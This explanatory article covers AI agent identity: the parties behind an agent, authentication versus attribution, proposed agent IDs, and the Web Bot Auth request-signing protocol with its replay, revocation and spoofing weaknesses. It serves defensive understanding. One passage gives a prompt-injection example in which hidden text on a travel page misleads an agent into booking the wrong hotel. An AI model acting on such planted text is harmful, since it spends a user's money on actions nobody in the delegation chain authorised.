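# AI agent identity and provider authentication: what they establish about who operates an agent

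## Who may stand behind an AI agent, and what identifying one can mean

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, to carry out a task. Agent identity is the branch of computer security that deals with telling agents apart from people and other software, and with finding out who runs them and for whom. Most of its tools, such as passwords, website certificates and the accounts that companies give to their own automated programs, are older than AI agents. These tools are harder to apply to agents, partly because an agent visiting a website may have several companies and people behind it, while a person logging in usually represents only one party. Proof about one of the parties behind an agent is often not proof about the others.

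### The parties to one hotel booking

Suppose Ana, who works for an engineering firm, needs a room in Lisbon for two nights. Her firm buys its travel through an agency, which offers its clients a chat assistant. The agency rents the assistant from a software company, writes its instructions (prefer refundable rates, stay under the client's limit) and connects it to the agency's booking accounts. The software company has no AI model of its own, so it sends each step of the work to a model that another company hosts, and pays per call. Ana types her request, a copy of the agent starts up, and seconds later the hotel's website receives a request for a room.

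| Term | In the booking | Records on hand |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that hosts the AI model | The paying account and the text of each model call |
| Agent provider | The software company that runs the agent service | Its customer list, its logs, and any key that signs the agent's web traffic |
| Operator | The travel agency, which deployed this agent and controls its task | The agent's instructions and the booking accounts |
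| User | Ana, or the firm she books for | The request and the spending limit |
| Agent product | The assistant as the software company sells it to every agency | A name and a version number |
| Agent instance | The one copy that started when Ana typed | The history of this conversation |

If the hotel's manager asks whose agent this is, "the software company's", "the travel agency's" and "Ana's" are all correct. The most useful answer depends on what went wrong. If the agent is sending a thousand malformed requests a minute, the manager needs the software company, which can switch it off. If the agent is following instructions to book ten rooms and cancel nine, the manager needs the travel agency. If nobody turns up, the manager needs Ana or the firm's card.

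One party can also fill several roles. With a consumer chat assistant, one company may both host the model and run the agent, and the customer is both operator and user. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer fills nearly every role alone, so no provider holds any account records. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer chain, in which one company runs a system for a second, which modifies it and serves it to a third party.

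Instances are the hardest item in the table to define. Chan and colleagues define an instance by a context window (the text the model can draw on) and the user who started it, which makes it roughly one chat session. By their definition, asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out that one configured agent may run as thousands of simultaneous processes. They distinguish the identities of the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority granted to it. A credential for the running process shows that a trusted process is communicating, but does not guarantee what that process will do next.

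*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a scenario, set in 2030, that shows how hard it can be to trace agents to whoever is responsible for them. A householder taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist. Nobody claims the agent that approved a crucial step, which identified itself only by a product name and a build number.

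Arbel and colleagues, a group of legal scholars and a philosopher, distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an agent's action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts agents into distinct and lasting units with coherent goals. They think the law will need both, because penalizing people will not always restrain software they barely supervise. Even someone who doubts this needs some way to tell agents apart, because otherwise the hotel may bill one customer for another customer's agent.

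### What a site can check, and what someone has to work out later

*Authentication* means checking that a party holds the credential for the identifier it claims. The Digital Government Hub's glossary, which draws on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as proof of "possession and control" of authenticators bound to an account. *Authorisation* means deciding or proving what a party may do.

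The hotel can easily establish one of the two without the other. It may confirm that the request comes from the software company's service, while the agent is booking a €400 suite against a limit of €150. Or the agency may pay with a prepaid voucher code, so the hotel can be sure that someone has paid for the room without learning who. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, makes the general points that knowing which software sent a request reveals little about whether a site should allow it, and that a site can establish an agent's authority without knowing the person who gave it.

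*Delegation* is the passing of authority from a user to an agent, or from one agent to another. It can fail even when all of a service's checks succeed. For example, hidden text on a travel page could mislead an agent into booking the wrong hotel. The hotel's checks would succeed because the agent's credential is genuine and the account has permission to book, even though nobody in the delegation chain asked for that room.

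Real delegation can also leave no trace. Suppose Ana gives the assistant her password for the hotel's loyalty scheme. The hotel then sees Ana log in, and if she later disputes a non-refundable rate, it cannot tell from its log whether she or the agent chose it. South (2025) calls this impersonation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, and wants credentials that name the user and the agent separately, so that the log can record both. The practice is common. In *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent security, NIST describes people giving agents their personal and company passwords. It considers consumer agents the harder case because businesses have little or no control over how these agents identify themselves. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on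 shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for software.

*Attribution* means establishing, usually afterwards, who was responsible for an action. It can succeed without authentication. The booking arrived with no proof of origin, but the card payment leads to the agency, and the agency's logs lead to Ana. Attribution usually depends on combining records held by different parties. As *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains, the model provider sees the calls to its model but not what the agent does in the world, while an investigator can watch the agent but can't see those calls or the account behind them.

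*Correlation* requires less. It means linking separate actions or accounts to one source by features they share. The hotel notices forty bookings, each under a different name, all with the same odd spacing in the telephone number and all cancelled ten minutes before the deadline. It has good grounds to think that one source made them, but it doesn't know who that source is.

### Keys, signatures and tokens

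Much of what software can prove about itself depends on a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and can publish the public key. To sign a message, the owner's software uses the message and the private key to compute a string of bits called a digital signature. Anyone who has the public key can check the signature against the message. If someone changes the dates of Ana's stay in a signed message on its way to the hotel, the check fails. The US federal standard, NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, specifies that the public key "corresponds to but is not the same as the private key", and the scheme is useful only because nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one.

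The hotel learns from a valid signature only that someone with use of the private key signed the message, not who that was. The signature would look the same whether the key is on the software company's server or on a laptop that a former employee took home.

A separate step has to tie the key to a name. For ordinary websites, organisations called certificate authorities check who owns the site and issue a certificate that connects the owner to the key. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for automated visitors, instead ties the key to the web address where the key's owner publishes it. In both cases, how far the name can be trusted depends on how carefully someone made that connection, which cryptography cannot establish.

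A bearer token is weaker because it is a string that works for whoever holds it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), which specifies how to use such tokens with a widespread system for granting software access to accounts, states that any holder can use one "without demonstrating possession of a cryptographic key". If the agency gives all its agents the same token, the hotel sees only the agency's account and cannot tell Ana's agent from any other. If the token leaks, a thief's booking also looks like the agency's. NIST notes that developers often leave tokens and API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Tokens that work only together with proof that the sender holds a particular key are a partial remedy.

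Names that software gives itself are weaker still. Chan and colleagues observe that any attacker can copy a text string containing an AI system's name. South warns that open registration lets software obtain even a client ID, the label under which an agent's software registers with a service, with no link to a real developer or any accountable party.

### The proposal for agent IDs

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed the first detailed design for agent IDs, building on brief earlier discussions. They compared agents with objects that already carry identifiers, such as aircraft. A tail number leads to the maintenance and incident history of one aircraft, while a type certificate covers every aircraft of that model. At the time, the published documentation of AI systems described whole systems, and the tokens that agents used for services such as hotel booking identified a user or device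 only within a single service.

In this proposal, an ID consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier has two parts, one shared by all instances of a system and one unique to the instance. Attributes can be almost any information about the instance, but the proposed first version has three: the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and links to the IDs of any instances that this one created or was created by.

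Agent IDs have at least three proposed uses. When an agent malfunctions across many websites, the sites can report its ID to the company running it, which can shut it down. An auditor can attach a certificate to an ID after checking the agent's history for signs of tampering. And when a swarm of sub-agents makes scam telephone calls, investigators can follow the links between IDs back to the first agent and then to the person who started it.

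Neither the operator nor the user is among the three suggested attributes. Chan and colleagues thought a user identifier might be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, such as an agent that works with critical infrastructure, partly for privacy reasons. In the scam-call case, the ID leads police to the companies that ran the agents, and police can then use those companies' logs, perhaps after getting a warrant, to find who was behind the calls. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that investigators could often find the companies through internet addresses anyway, and that the ID might only save time.

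Chan and colleagues also warned that an attacker might alter an ID on its way to the site, forge one in a company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. A company's signature on the ID deals with forgery, but preventing the misuse of a genuine ID requires binding it to the particular messages that the agent sends. They therefore advised against treating an ID as conclusive evidence in an investigation, since an innocent user could be blamed for somebody else's agent.

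Later lists include more about the people involved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for a record of the agent instance, the operator, the human or process that authorised the agent, its tools, and the scope and validity period of its authority, along with enough evidence to reconstruct what the agent did. Keeping such a record is demanding, and easiest inside one organisation. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and they leave external agents from untrusted sources, such as the hotel's visitor, out of the project's initial scope.

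### Why anyone would want to know

How much of that record a site needs depends on why it wants to identify the agent. Flanagan, writing after a November 2026 meeting of the engineers who set internet standards, gives several reasons, and they require different information.

Assigning liability requires the most information about who is behind an agent. If the agent exceeds Ana's budget or discloses something confidential, someone has to find out which parties took part, what authority each had and what each did. Improving service requires far less, since a hotel that wants to send its room list in a format convenient for software only needs to know that the visitor is software. Security requirements fall in between. To limit a flood of requests, a stable label may be enough for the hotel to recognize the agent and slow down or block its requests, but access to a customer's account requires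 evidence that the customer allowed it.

A business that depends on advertisements and upgrade offers may also want to recognise agents so it can treat them differently, because an agent that compares prices and completes the purchase never sees either. The business doesn't need Ana's name to do this, and Flanagan says of the agent itself, "You may not even need to identify it."

So a claim that somebody has "identified" an agent means little until it is clear which of these questions the evidence answers:

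1. **Which provider?** This means the company that runs the agent service and, where it is a different company, the one that hosts the model.
2. **Which agent?** A product name covers every customer's copy. To investigate one booking, the hotel needs the instance.
3. **Which operator?** Someone deployed this agent and controls its task, and may have no public connection to the provider beyond a paid account.
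4. **On whose authority?** In Ana's case the answer is a chain. Her firm allowed the trip and set the limit, she instructed the agency's assistant, and the assistant may have passed the price search on to another agent.

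## Web Bot Auth and what a signed request proves

Web Bot Auth is a way for automated software to sign the requests it sends to websites. It mainly addresses which provider a request came from. Cloudflare, which delivers and filters traffic for many websites, published the proposal in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, set up a working group for it that October. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the protocol as the group adopted it on 1 September 2026. The protocol applies to search crawlers and link checkers as much as to AI agents, and crawlers had the identification problem first.

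### Names, addresses and shared secrets

The oldest way to recognise an automated visitor is the User-Agent string, a line of text in which the sending software gives its name. The string isn't verified, so a scraper that writes "Googlebot" there looks like Google's crawler. Many honest agents use an ordinary browser engine such as Chromium and identify themselves as Chromium so that pages display properly. A site then can't tell from the string that the visitor is an agent.

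IP addresses are harder to fake, and some companies publish lists of the ones their software uses. But agent companies often rent their servers. The cloud platform and the agent company then both list the same address, and little ties the agent company's list to whoever is using the machine. Platforms also share addresses between tenants and reassign them, so a site's list of approved addresses is out of date "the week after it is written" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). An agent company can buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

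Sites can also look up which domain an IP address belongs to, a check called reverse DNS. Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare went through all three methods at the July 2025 session that led to the working group. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), he mentioned operational problems with reverse DNS and said that 30% of traffic came from neither people nor browsers.

The remaining option is a shared secret, a password or token that the agent's company gives each site and the agent presents on every visit. This works for a handful of partners, but an agent that might visit the site of any hotel in Lisbon would need an arrangement with every hotel beforehand. Each hotel's copy could also leak, and the company would then have to replace the secret everywhere. Meunier and Major therefore required their design to work without an earlier relationship between the agent and the site.

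### Signing a request

Suppose the software company behind Ana's assistant owns the domain assistant.example, and the hotel owns hotel.example. The software company publishes its public key in a key directory, a file at a fixed address on its domain. When the assistant looks for a room for two nights, its request might look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
GET /rooms?nights=2 HTTP/1.1
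Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: trip="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: trip=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="trip");
    created=1790845200;expires=1790845260;
    keyid="Zk3v...9QE";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: trip=:hT8x...Qw==:
```

Web Bot Auth adds the three headers below the first two lines, which the request would contain anyway. `Signature-Agent` gives the address where the hotel can find the public key. `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers and a few facts about the signature, and `Signature` holds the signature itself. The label `trip` shows that the three headers belong together, because one request may carry several signatures.

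The items in brackets are the covered components, the parts of the request that nobody can change without breaking the signature. `@authority` is the domain the agent is contacting, here hotel.example. Every signature must cover the `Signature-Agent` entry and either `@authority` or the full web address. The software company has also chosen to cover two optional components, `@method` (here GET, a request to read a page) and `@path` (here /rooms, the page requested).

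The `created` and `expires` values count seconds from the start of 1970. Here they are 09:00:00 and 09:01:00 UTC on 1 October 2026, so the signature is valid for one minute. The `keyid` is a fingerprint of the public key, computed with a standard hash function, so the company can't choose it freely and anyone who has the key can recompute it. The `tag` marks the signature as a Web Bot Auth one, because the general standard for signing web messages, which the IETF published in 2024, has other uses.

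To produce the signature, the company's software first writes the covered values out as a short text:

```
"@authority": hotel.example
"@method": GET
"@path": /rooms
"signature-agent";key="trip": "https://assistant.example"
"@signature-params": (the component list, times, keyid and tag)
```

It then signs this text with the private key. It doesn't send the text with the request, because the hotel can rebuild it from what arrives. If someone changed /rooms to /account on the way, the check would fail. But `@path` leaves out everything after the question mark, so someone could change `nights=2` to `nights=20` and the signature would still pass. To prevent that, the software company could cover each query parameter separately or cover the full address, which is simpler but fails if a server in between reorders the parameters.

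### Checking the signature

The hotel's own server can do the checking, or the hotel can leave it to a company like Cloudflare whose servers stand in front of the site. The steps are these:

1. Read the three headers, and ignore any signature whose tag is not `web-bot-auth`.
2. Check that the signature has not expired.
3. Look among the stored keys for one that has this `keyid` and came from assistant.example's directory.
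4. If there is none, fetch the directory from `https://assistant.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. The server there has to return the file directly, because the hotel must not follow a redirect to another address.
5. Rebuild the signed text from the request and check the signature against the key.

The hotel's server fetches the directory only for the first request from an unfamiliar agent and uses the stored copy for later ones. In Meunier and Major's sample directory, the copy is valid for one day. The fetch carries a small risk because a stranger chooses the address the server contacts. Sites should limit the size and duration of the download and refuse addresses inside their own networks.

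The signature is *verified* if everything matches, *invalid* if a check fails, and *unverified* if the hotel couldn't get enough information to decide, for example because the directory was offline. Meunier and Major think it safer to treat an unverified request as one signal among others than to count it as verified or invalid.

Step 3 requires the key and the address to match as a pair, and a site that skips this is easy to fool. A fraudster who owns rogue.example could publish a key there and send the hotel one honestly labelled request. The hotel would fetch the rogue directory and store the key. The fraudster's next request gives `https://assistant.example` as its `Signature-Agent` but is signed with the rogue key. If the hotel looks keys up by `keyid` alone, it finds the stored rogue key, accepts the signature, and logs a verified visit from assistant.example. The software company couldn't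 notice or stop this, because the hotel never contacts its directory. If the hotel searches for the pair, it finds no such key under assistant.example, fetches the real directory, and doesn't find it there either.

At the working group's meeting in Montréal in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland raised the reverse problem that anyone can copy another party's public key and host it at their own address, which the minutes record as an impersonation risk (IETF, 2025). The September 2026 draft reduces this risk. A fraudster who copies the software company's public key still can't sign anything with it, and the company's own signatures cover the `Signature-Agent` entry, so nobody can relabel them as coming from rogue.example. Meunier and Major also recommend that a directory server sign the file it sends with every key listed in it, which someone who has only copied the public keys can't do. They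 still allow several domains to publish the same key, so a site that trusts a key under one domain can't infer anything about it under another.

### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that "a holder of a key that URL publishes signed the covered message". It reveals "nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. They leave those questions to the site's own policy.

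As with any signature, anyone who holds the key can sign with it, whether or not they own it. The URL is only an address, and fetching the directory over an encrypted connection shows only that the named host was serving those keys at that moment. If somebody registers assistant-travel.example and publishes keys there, their signatures will be valid, and the hotel has to notice that this isn't the company it knows.

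The draft also lets a signer keep its keys at a non-standard address, but the site receiving the request learns less from keys stored there. Internet rules reserve the standard location for whoever runs the domain. On a host shared by many customers, any of them might control a page at another address, and the encrypted connection authenticates only the host.

In Ana's case, the hotel has good evidence that the request came from someone who could use assistant.example's key. If the hotel knows from another source that the software company owns that domain, it can name the provider. It may also learn which product sent the request, since Meunier and Major advise giving two agents separate keys and directories if their company wants to distinguish them. But the protocol doesn't require anything that would identify the particular copy Ana started.

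The travel agency, the operator here, does not appear in the request. Neither would any other agency that rents the assistant. Similarly, a remote browsing platform may sign for many customers who each direct their own agents. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a category for this arrangement, called signed agents. Ana doesn't appear in the request either, partly by design. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person exposes personal information and would let sites track that person, and they suggest keys that stand for a company, a role or an automated service.

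A signer can also add a header that describes what the agent intends to do, and sign that too. The hotel would then know that the key holder made this statement, but would still have to decide whether to believe it.

Two signatures on one request don't establish authority either. In an example from the draft, Alice's agent uses a remote browser to fetch a page. The agent signs the request, then the browser service adds a second signature that covers the first. The site can tell that the browser service forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but it can't tell whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it, because Meunier and Major leave delegation to a separate specification.

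### Copied signatures and unsigned orders

A signature is a string of characters in a request, so anyone who obtains the request can send it again, which is called a replay. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the request in transit, but intermediary servers handle it, sites may log it, and some users paste requests into other companies' tools. How useful a copied signature is depends on what it covers.

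| What the signature covers | What a copier can still do before it expires |
|---|---|
| The domain only | Ask the same site for any page, with any method and any content |
| Domain, method and path | Change the query (the nights, say) and the content |
| Method and full address | Change the content |
| Method, full address and a digest of the content | Send the same request again |

The draft requires only the first row. The signature in its sample request covers just the domain and the `Signature-Agent` entry, and is valid for 11,111 seconds, a little over three hours. During that time, it works much like the bearer tokens that Jones and Hardt described, but only at one site.

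Short signature lifetimes limit how long a copied request can be reused. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests roughly a minute. Rijo connects Cloudflare's advice to the fact that Cloudflare doesn't check for repeated nonces. A nonce is a random value that the signer uses once, so a site that remembers the nonces it has seen can refuse a second request with the same one. The draft leaves this check to each site. It is difficult for a large site because all its servers have to share a single record and update it without any gap in which a duplicate could be accepted. A site that is suspicious of a signature can also refuse the request and ask for a new one that includes a nonce. Very short lifetimes can cause valid requests to be rejected when the signer's clock and the site's differ.

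A separate weakness is that none of the standard components covers a request's body, which holds its content. Ana's search is a GET and normally has no body. The booking that follows is more likely to be a POST, a request that submits data, with the guest's name, the dates and the card number in the body. To cover the body, the software company would have to hash it, send the hash in an extra header called `Content-Digest`, and sign that header.

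Meunier and Major make signing a digest of the request body optional. They point out that most automated traffic consists of GET requests, and that a compulsory digest would force every agent to hold a complete body in memory instead of sending it piece by piece. That seems sensible for crawlers, but when an agent spends money, the signature on one order may also be valid for a different order. If the software company later disputes the dates on Ana's booking, the strength of the hotel's case depends on whether the signature covered a digest.

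### A stolen key and a 24-hour cache

The draft has no revocation mechanism, so a company cannot announce that a key is no longer valid. It can only delete the key from its directory and wait for sites to fetch the new version.

Suppose a thief copies the software company's private key on Sunday night. At 09:55 on Monday, the hotel fetches the company's key directory and stores it for 24 hours. At 10:00, the company discovers the theft, deletes the key and publishes a replacement, as Meunier and Major advise. At 23:00, the thief sends the hotel a booking signed with the stolen key and gives `https://assistant.example` as the source. The hotel's stored copy still lists that key with that address, so the signature passes. Signatures made with the stolen key will keep passing until the copy expires at 09:55 on Tuesday, nearly a day after the company deleted the key.

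How long other sites accept the stolen key depends on when they last happened to fetch the directory. An airline that last fetched it at 11:00 on Sunday stops accepting the key an hour after the company removes it. A car-hire firm that has never received a request from the assistant fetches the new directory when the thief's request arrives, doesn't find the key, and so doesn't attribute the request to the software company. The company can't make the hotel refresh its copy sooner, because the protocol gives it no way to contact the sites that hold copies. It could have set a shorter storage time beforehand, but sites would then have had to fetch the directory more often.

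According to Meunier and Major, short signature lifetimes are the only measure that acts faster than this. That is true for copied signatures, but short lifetimes help little here, because a thief who holds the private key can sign every request with new timestamps.

An outage can extend the period further. The hotel must not discard its stored keys just because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major chose this rule because otherwise a company whose server went down would lose its identity at every site at once, but it also means the hotel keeps accepting a stolen key until it can fetch the directory again.

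The hotel's log shows a verified request from assistant.example at 23:00 on Monday, but the software company did not send it. To discover this, an investigator would need to know when the company deleted the key, or see the company's own record of what its agents sent that night.

### What the address is worth in an investigation

Even so, the signed address is a much better identifier than a User-Agent string. Suppose the hotel reviews three months of traffic and finds 2,300 signed requests from 190 IP addresses, made with three different keys. If all three keys were in assistant.example's directory, the hotel can group the requests, study how that visitor behaves and set a limit for it. Meunier and Major list bot auditing among the uses that need only the address.

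The grouping still works after a key change because the identifier is the directory's address, which stays the same. The software company publishes the new key beside the old one, starts signing with the new key, and later removes the old one. If a site has a key but can't connect it to an address, it can identify the visitor only by the key's fingerprint. It then loses track of the visitor the first time the key changes, because nothing links the new fingerprint to the old one.

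Key pairs also make better evidence than shared secrets. If the hotel and the software company shared a secret, the hotel could have produced the signature itself, and the company could say so in a dispute. Meunier and Major forbid shared-secret signatures for this reason. With a key pair, the hotel can show the signature to a third party who trusts neither side.

That only works if the hotel has kept the signed parts of the request and its own copy of the directory, because by March the company will probably have removed the key it used in October. If the hotel has only a log line that reads "verified", others have to take its word for it. If the directory server signed its file, as the draft recommends, a saved copy would also show that the key's holder had put the key forward for that domain at a stated time.

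The 2,300 requests are grouped by address, though, and many people may be behind that address. If one customer of one travel agency made forty abusive bookings, they are grouped with everyone else's. The hotel can give the times and details to the software company and ask it to check its customer records, which is a more promising lead than a rented IP address would have been.

A blocked sender can also discard its history by registering another domain and publishing a new key. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, and write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". They do rule out one easier method by having sites ignore anything after a question mark in a key's address. Otherwise, one file of keys could appear under any number of addresses, each with a clean record.

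### Requests with no signature

Most web requests carry no signature. An unsigned request might come from a person, an agent whose company hasn't adopted the protocol, or a scraper whose operator doesn't want it recognised. Meunier and Major state that a missing signature doesn't show that the sender is automated, human or evading anything.

Google calls its implementation of Web Bot Auth experimental and signs only some of its agent's requests, Rijo reports, and it advises sites to keep relying on IP addresses and reverse DNS by default. Meta began signing requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026 without announcing it. DataDome, a bot-detection company, noticed the change, and few of the requests carried a signature at the end of that month, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. An unsigned request with Muse's name on it could therefore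 be from Meta or from an impostor. A site that blocked all unsigned Muse requests would turn away mostly genuine visits if impostors are rare, and it cannot tell from the signatures whether they are.

A signature that the site can't check points to a server failure at least as much as to fraud. The directory may be offline, in which case no site without a stored copy can check any request that names it.

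### The charter and the state of the standard

The working group's charter, which the IETF's *WG Action* announced on 23 October 2025, covers AI agents that retrieve or interact with content on behalf of end users. It puts authentication of those users out of scope, so the group couldn't have added it to the protocol without changing the charter. The charter also excludes reputation, any common vocabulary for what bots intend to do, and techniques for telling people apart from bots that don't take part.

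The IETF also limited the work to sites that mainly serve people, leaving out the interfaces that programs use to communicate, including those between agents. The standard is meant to cover the assistant if it books through the hotel's public website, but not if it makes the same booking through a data connection that the hotel offers to travel agencies.

The charter does include plans for a second specification, which would let a site look up more about a bot using a familiar identifier such as its domain name. The hotel could eventually use this to learn more about the software company. Both specifications were due to go to the IETF's approving committee in April 2026, with an operating guide due in August. Instead, the group had no document of its own for about its first ten months, while Cloudflare and others were already using the protocol.

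Some of the delay came from disagreement about whether the group should do this work at all. At the Montréal meeting, several participants wanted it to define the problem before discussing solutions. Alissa Cooper asked whether sites really care who a bot is, or whether identity is a poor proxy for its behavior. Brian Campbell thought that mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates when they open an encrypted connection, would require fewer resources. Meunier and Major prefer signatures inside the request because such signatures can pass through intermediary servers and don't require changes to the encryption software. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

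The argument was still open in July 2026, when the IETF (2026) scheduled forty minutes for Web Bot Auth and forty for *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026). The latter proposes controlling automated traffic without tying requests to a particular sender.

The group adopted the signature draft on 1 September as an official working document, intended to become a full standard, but the approving committee had not yet taken it up. That first version still seems to be current, and it expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Details can change before then. For example, earlier versions used a simpler form of the `Signature-Agent` header, which some deployed software still sends.

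Cloudflare has started work on what the charter leaves out. On 5 November 2026 it announced a coalition for "trusted agent delegation", which plans to bring standards bodies proposals for agents that can prove both who they are and whom they work for. Rijo (2026) notes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the coalition's members are unnamed.

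## Hosted agents and the one signature that covers many customers

Suppose the software company behind Ana's assistant stops running its own browsers and rents them from a cloud platform that also serves thousands of other companies. If the platform signs every request with its own key, the hotel's log shows the platform but no longer shows the software company. Consumer assistants create the same problem, because one company signs for all its users.

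### What OpenAI, Google and Browserbase sign

OpenAI's ChatGPT Work has a "Cloud browser" that signs its requests. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, each request names `https://chatgpt.com` as the signer, and website owners can use the signature to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT. The document describes no field for the customer, the user or the session. Akamai, Cloudflare and other companies that check signatures for websites put this traffic under their existing entry for ChatGPT agent, so a site can't use that entry to treat Cloud browser traffic differently from ChatGPT agent traffic.

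Simon Willison, a software developer, published the headers of a ChatGPT agent request from August 2025. The signature covered the site's domain, the method, the path and the signer's address, and it was valid for one hour. It came with a key fingerprint and a nonce, but nothing that identified a user or a session. The hotel could quote the nonce in a complaint, like a reference number, but that would help only if OpenAI stores nonces with its account records, which OpenAI doesn't mention doing.

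The missing customer field matters more now than it did in the summer. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI was telling sites that the Cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments. By late November, it was encouraging partner sites to let the browser through their sign-in and checkout pages. If the browser signs in to Ana's hotel account, the hotel learns this from its own login system, and the signature shows only that the request came through ChatGPT. Similarly, OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* says its network addresses identify a network that OpenAI runs, "not a specific user or workspace", and developers whose ChatGPT apps need to know the user have to set up a separate login.

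Agents on Google's servers use the name Google-Agent when they browse or act at a user's request. Google's *Changelog* dates the name to 20 March 2026 and the instructions for checking its signatures to 4 May. According to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, the signed requests come from `https://agent.bot.goog`. Google describes no field for identifying the user or session. The address is specific to the agents, so a site can limit them without affecting Google's search crawler. But Google signs only some of the agents' requests, so a site that blocks the signed address will still receive the unsigned ones.

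Browserbase rents out browsers to companies whose agents need to use the web. Its *Agent Auth & Identity* explains that website owners can choose to allow "Browserbase sessions", which treats its customers as one group. Browserbase can tell accounts apart by their API keys, but customers don't present those keys to the sites they visit. *Agent Auth & Identity* also says that signed sessions can prove they are "legitimate user-authorized agents". The signature can't prove that, since Meunier and Major leave authorisation out of the protocol. Instead, a site gets Browserbase's opinion of its customers. Browserbase was more accurate when it announced the partnership with Cloudflare, writing that it would "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents.

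Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator, the company that runs the service, and labels the access "Intermediary", meaning that end users can control what the agent does. In *Verified bots*, Cloudflare warns that a site may trust an intermediary "but not necessarily every end user driving it". Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the end user in the `Forwarded` header, which intermediary servers already use to record whom a request came from. Depending on what the header contains, a site might be able to single out one user. The site would still have to trust the intermediary to identify the user correctly, and anyone who handled the request on the way could change the header unless the signature covered it.

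### Where the key and its address can be

The simplest design uses one platform key for all customers. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, launched signing for its AgentCore Browser this way in October 2025. AWS's *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth* still described this arrangement in April 2026, with a valid signature confirming that the request comes from Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AWS registers the public keys with the companies that check signatures, and a customer only has to switch signing on.

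*Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026), a proposal to the IETF working group, raises two objections to this design. The first is that a customer that changes platforms loses its identity and any access that sites have given it. The second is that the platform becomes accountable instead of "the party that actually directs the agent's behavior".

A platform can instead give each customer a key and publish it for them. AWS intends to do this once the protocol is final. Its *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* gives the example of a financial company, FinCo, that shares the address of its own key directory with its suppliers. A supplier could then allow FinCo's agents 100 requests a minute, stop them from creating accounts, and block all other signed agents. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) describes the same plan and notes that the plan does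 not identify individual users.

In Singh's version of this design, the customer creates the private key and never shares it, and a directory host publishes only the public half. The host may be the browser platform or a separate company. Before publishing a key, the host asks the customer to sign a random value to show that they hold the private key. Someone who breaks into the host can still publish false keys, but can't sign with the customers' real ones. A customer accused of abuse also can't plausibly claim that the platform made the signature. AWS says it will issue its customers' keys, so its customers may be able to make that claim.

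Separate keys alone are not enough to tell customers apart. Under Meunier and Major's protocol, a site identifies a visitor by the address of its directory, and Singh reports that at least one widely used checking service attributes every key in a directory to one agent. If a platform lists 10,000 customers' keys in one file, that service treats them all as one visitor. Singh prefers giving each customer a separate subdomain and directory, which works with existing checking software. A site could also treat each combination of directory and key as its own visitor. This requires no change by the platform, but the site would lose a customer's record whenever that customer's key changed, and a blocked customer might get back in by changing keys.

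Finally, customers can publish keys under their own domains. Kernel, another cloud browser company, lets customers create a key pair, put the public key on their own website and load an extension that signs the browser's requests. Customers can take this identity to another platform, but they still have to trust Kernel with the private key because the signing browser runs on Kernel's machines.

### One abusive customer among 10,000

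Suppose the platform, whose address is browsers.example, has 10,000 customers, and 200 of them send agents to the hotel. During a festival week, one of the 200 reserves rooms in bulk and cancels them just before the deadline. That customer's agents send 400 requests a minute, while the other 199 customers' agents together send 100.

**With one platform key**, the hotel can block browsers.example, which stops the abuse but also turns away 199 innocent customers. It can limit browsers.example to 100 requests a minute, but if it accepts requests at random, one in five gets through regardless of sender, so the abuser still makes 80 requests a minute and the other customers share 20. Or it can let the platform's agents search but not book, so Ana's assistant can find her a room but can't reserve it.

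To do better, the hotel needs information from outside the signature. It could look for shared payment cards, guest accounts or cancellation times and refuse only the requests that match. It can also complain to the platform, which has a strong reason to act because Cloudflare removes services from its global list of approved bots if they break its rules. If Cloudflare removed the platform, the other 9,999 customers could lose access to many sites the abuser never visited.

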